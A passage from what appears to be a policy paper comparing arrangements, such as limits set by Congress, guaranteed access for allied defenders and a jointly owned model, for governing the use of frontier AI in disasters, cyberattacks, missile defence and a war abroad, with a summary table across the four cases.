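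Tasked use therefore seems better for relief work and much of the repair after a cyberattack, while a copy is better for missile defence. In a war abroad (case D), an ally could send out its translation and supply planning as tasks, but it would probably want its own copy for anything that revealed where its troops were.

### Limits written by Congress

The Pentagon wants to use AI for anything lawful, and Amodei replied that the law permits too much surveillance. Congress could address both positions by changing the law. For example, if it banned bulk analysis of purchased records about Americans, the ban would immediately apply to every model the Pentagon uses, whatever the unpublished contracts contain. No developer would have to request that exclusion in its contract and risk losing business to a competitor that didn't.

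Having Congress set the limits by law is also the best answer to the complaint that companies have no mandate to restrict an elected government, because voters can read the law and vote out the legislators who wrote it. Congress may still protect people abroad less than a careful developer would.

In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence bill and sees both as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. At least two provisions affect developers: the proposed ban on supply-chain designations for declining contract terms, and the House's renewal of the Defense Production Act, which began as H.R. 7688. These provisions concern what the government may do to a developer and would not limit how the military uses a model it already has.

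A law that set such limits would apply in peacetime as well as in an emergency, so it would need no trigger. The Pentagon would keep control of the model. The limits would last until Congress repealed them or let them expire. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so it could revisit a rule on autonomous weapons as models became more reliable. The law could also include an exception agreed beforehand, such as one for automatic fire at incoming missiles.

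Congress is slow, however. The 2027 bill was still unfinished almost a year after Emil Michael asked Amodei his missile question. Enforcement would also be difficult, because legislators cannot act on a breach they never hear about, so any new limit should come with a duty to report breaches.

### Guaranteed access for allied defenders

American law offers little help to a hospital in France that loses access to an American model. To protect such users, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, advise allied governments to negotiate standing assurances like those that countries use for energy and defence supplies. The US government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it cut them off anyway.

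They also want governments that host developers to encourage special access schemes, which would take effect when a government restricted a model for the general public. The developer would keep running the model, with its home government's agreement, for national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries. The assurance of access would have no fixed end date. Under such a scheme, a French security firm might have kept access to Mythos 5 during the June export controls.

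Someone would have to decide who counts as a defender. A list of approved users is not enough, because national cyber agencies often break into foreign networks as well as protecting their own. The scheme would also need rules on which tasks were allowed, and tasked use would make it easier to check that the model was used only for those tasks.

The most serious objection is that a home government can override any promise made to foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge this, recalling that the United States kept the ability to deny access to its GPS satellite navigation service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because assurances of access are never fully credible. A published agreement would make a sudden cut-off more embarrassing and perhaps more expensive for Washington, but it could not prevent one.

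They therefore also advise allies to prepare a fallback. An organisation would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model on its own machines. It would regularly practise switching over. They estimate that the computers for this would cost a state with little AI capability of its own from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

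Recent tests indicate roughly how much capability a hospital would lose by switching. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, on a 32-step network attack like the one Mythos had carried out. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. These tests measure attack, but defenders need much the same skill to find dangerous flaws. The fallback could probably read logs and write routine repairs, but it would be much less help against an unreported flaw.

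Guarantees of this kind also favour one group of countries by design. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect that other states may face similar conditions. A country that wanted to stay on good terms with both powers might find such conditions unacceptable, even in return for guaranteed access.

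### A model owned by several countries

Allies would need fewer American promises if they had their own frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial research and computing resources, build one together. Members would govern the project collectively and have guaranteed access to the model. The paper cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents.

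The case for pooling is mostly about fixed costs, since training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or 20. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, on a computing cluster worth about $20 billion. They estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Researchers are more widely spread, and 87 of the 100 most cited in AI come from or work in a country other than the United States or China.

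Woodward and Rogoyski are more pessimistic. They see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to an independent frontier model, and they doubt that money alone can buy the leading laboratories' know-how. The EU plans computing centres with about 100,000 chips each, while a single American cluster, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not match American spending, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending much less. Those examples are stronger evidence that the partnership could build a good model than that it could build a leading one. But a model somewhat behind the frontier would still have been useful to European hospitals in June 2026, because Washington could not have switched it off.

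Joint ownership would cause the most trouble in a war abroad. Suppose Germany and Ireland were both members, and a country at war asked Germany for help with target lists. Ireland could block the request if every member had a veto, but if a majority decided, Irish money and computers might support one side in a war that Ireland wanted to stay out of. The Hague conventions make this worse, because a government that co-owns a model cannot describe its use as private trade.

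The members could avoid these votes by giving each country a copy of the model to use as it liked. They would then share the cost of development but no longer control one another's use. They would still import most of their chips, so an American export ban could slow development of the next model, although the existing one would keep running.

### The arrangements in the four cases

The table applies each arrangement to the test cases. The last column shows which neutrality promise a developer, or a group of states that owned a model, could still keep.

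| Arrangement | A: hurricane | B: cyberattack | C: missile attack | D: war abroad | Promise that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI charter with tasked use | Works well, even before landfall | Works if the charter's scope includes attacks on hospitals | Excluded | Covers only natural disasters in the warring countries | All three, within the charter |
| Computing reserve | Shortens the queue | Gives repair teams more capacity | Too slow to activate | Adds capacity for the side it helps | Equal terms for ordinary customers, if there is enough spare capacity |
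| Copy handed over beforehand | Works without a connection | Works, but may lack the newest skills | The fastest option | The ally keeps the model, and the developer loses sight of it | None that the developer can check |
| Limits set by Congress | Little effect on relief work | Can restrict what agencies do with personal data | Can approve automatic interception in advance | Bind US forces but not the ally | None, though narrower limits apply to every supplier |
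| Guaranteed access for allied defenders | Not designed for it | The best fit for allied hospitals | Protects networks only | Keeps the ally's network defence running | Staying out of warfare, if the tasks are limited to civilian networks |
| Multinational model | Members can share it | Members keep access if Washington cuts them off | Works only with copies installed beforehand | Members may disagree | Equal terms among members |

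A government could combine several of these arrangements. The United States, for example, could join an AI charter for hurricane response, keep a tested copy of a model for missile defence under limits set by Congress, and guarantee its allies access for network defence. Keeping the systems for each purpose separate would make it harder to turn relief software into a surveillance tool or to use wartime powers in a flood.

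The war abroad remains the hardest case because an ally wants help that its enemy does not get, and no contract can make that neutral. A developer can still limit its help. It might do the ally's translation and repair its hospital networks as tasks, refuse to prepare target lists, and offer the same medical and repair work to civilians on the other side. The developer would then keep a narrow promise about warfare and a limited one about equal terms, provided its home government allowed both.

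That condition also applies to the AI charter. If the US government treated a model's answers to foreigners as exports, American developers would need a licence to help Jamaica after a hurricane. A charter with members from several countries would cope better, because Mistral or a Chinese developer could take over some of the work. The satellite charter's members would have 180 days to adjust if one of them left, but Anthropic's customers had no notice in June 2026, so an AI charter would need to rehearse losing its largest members without notice.
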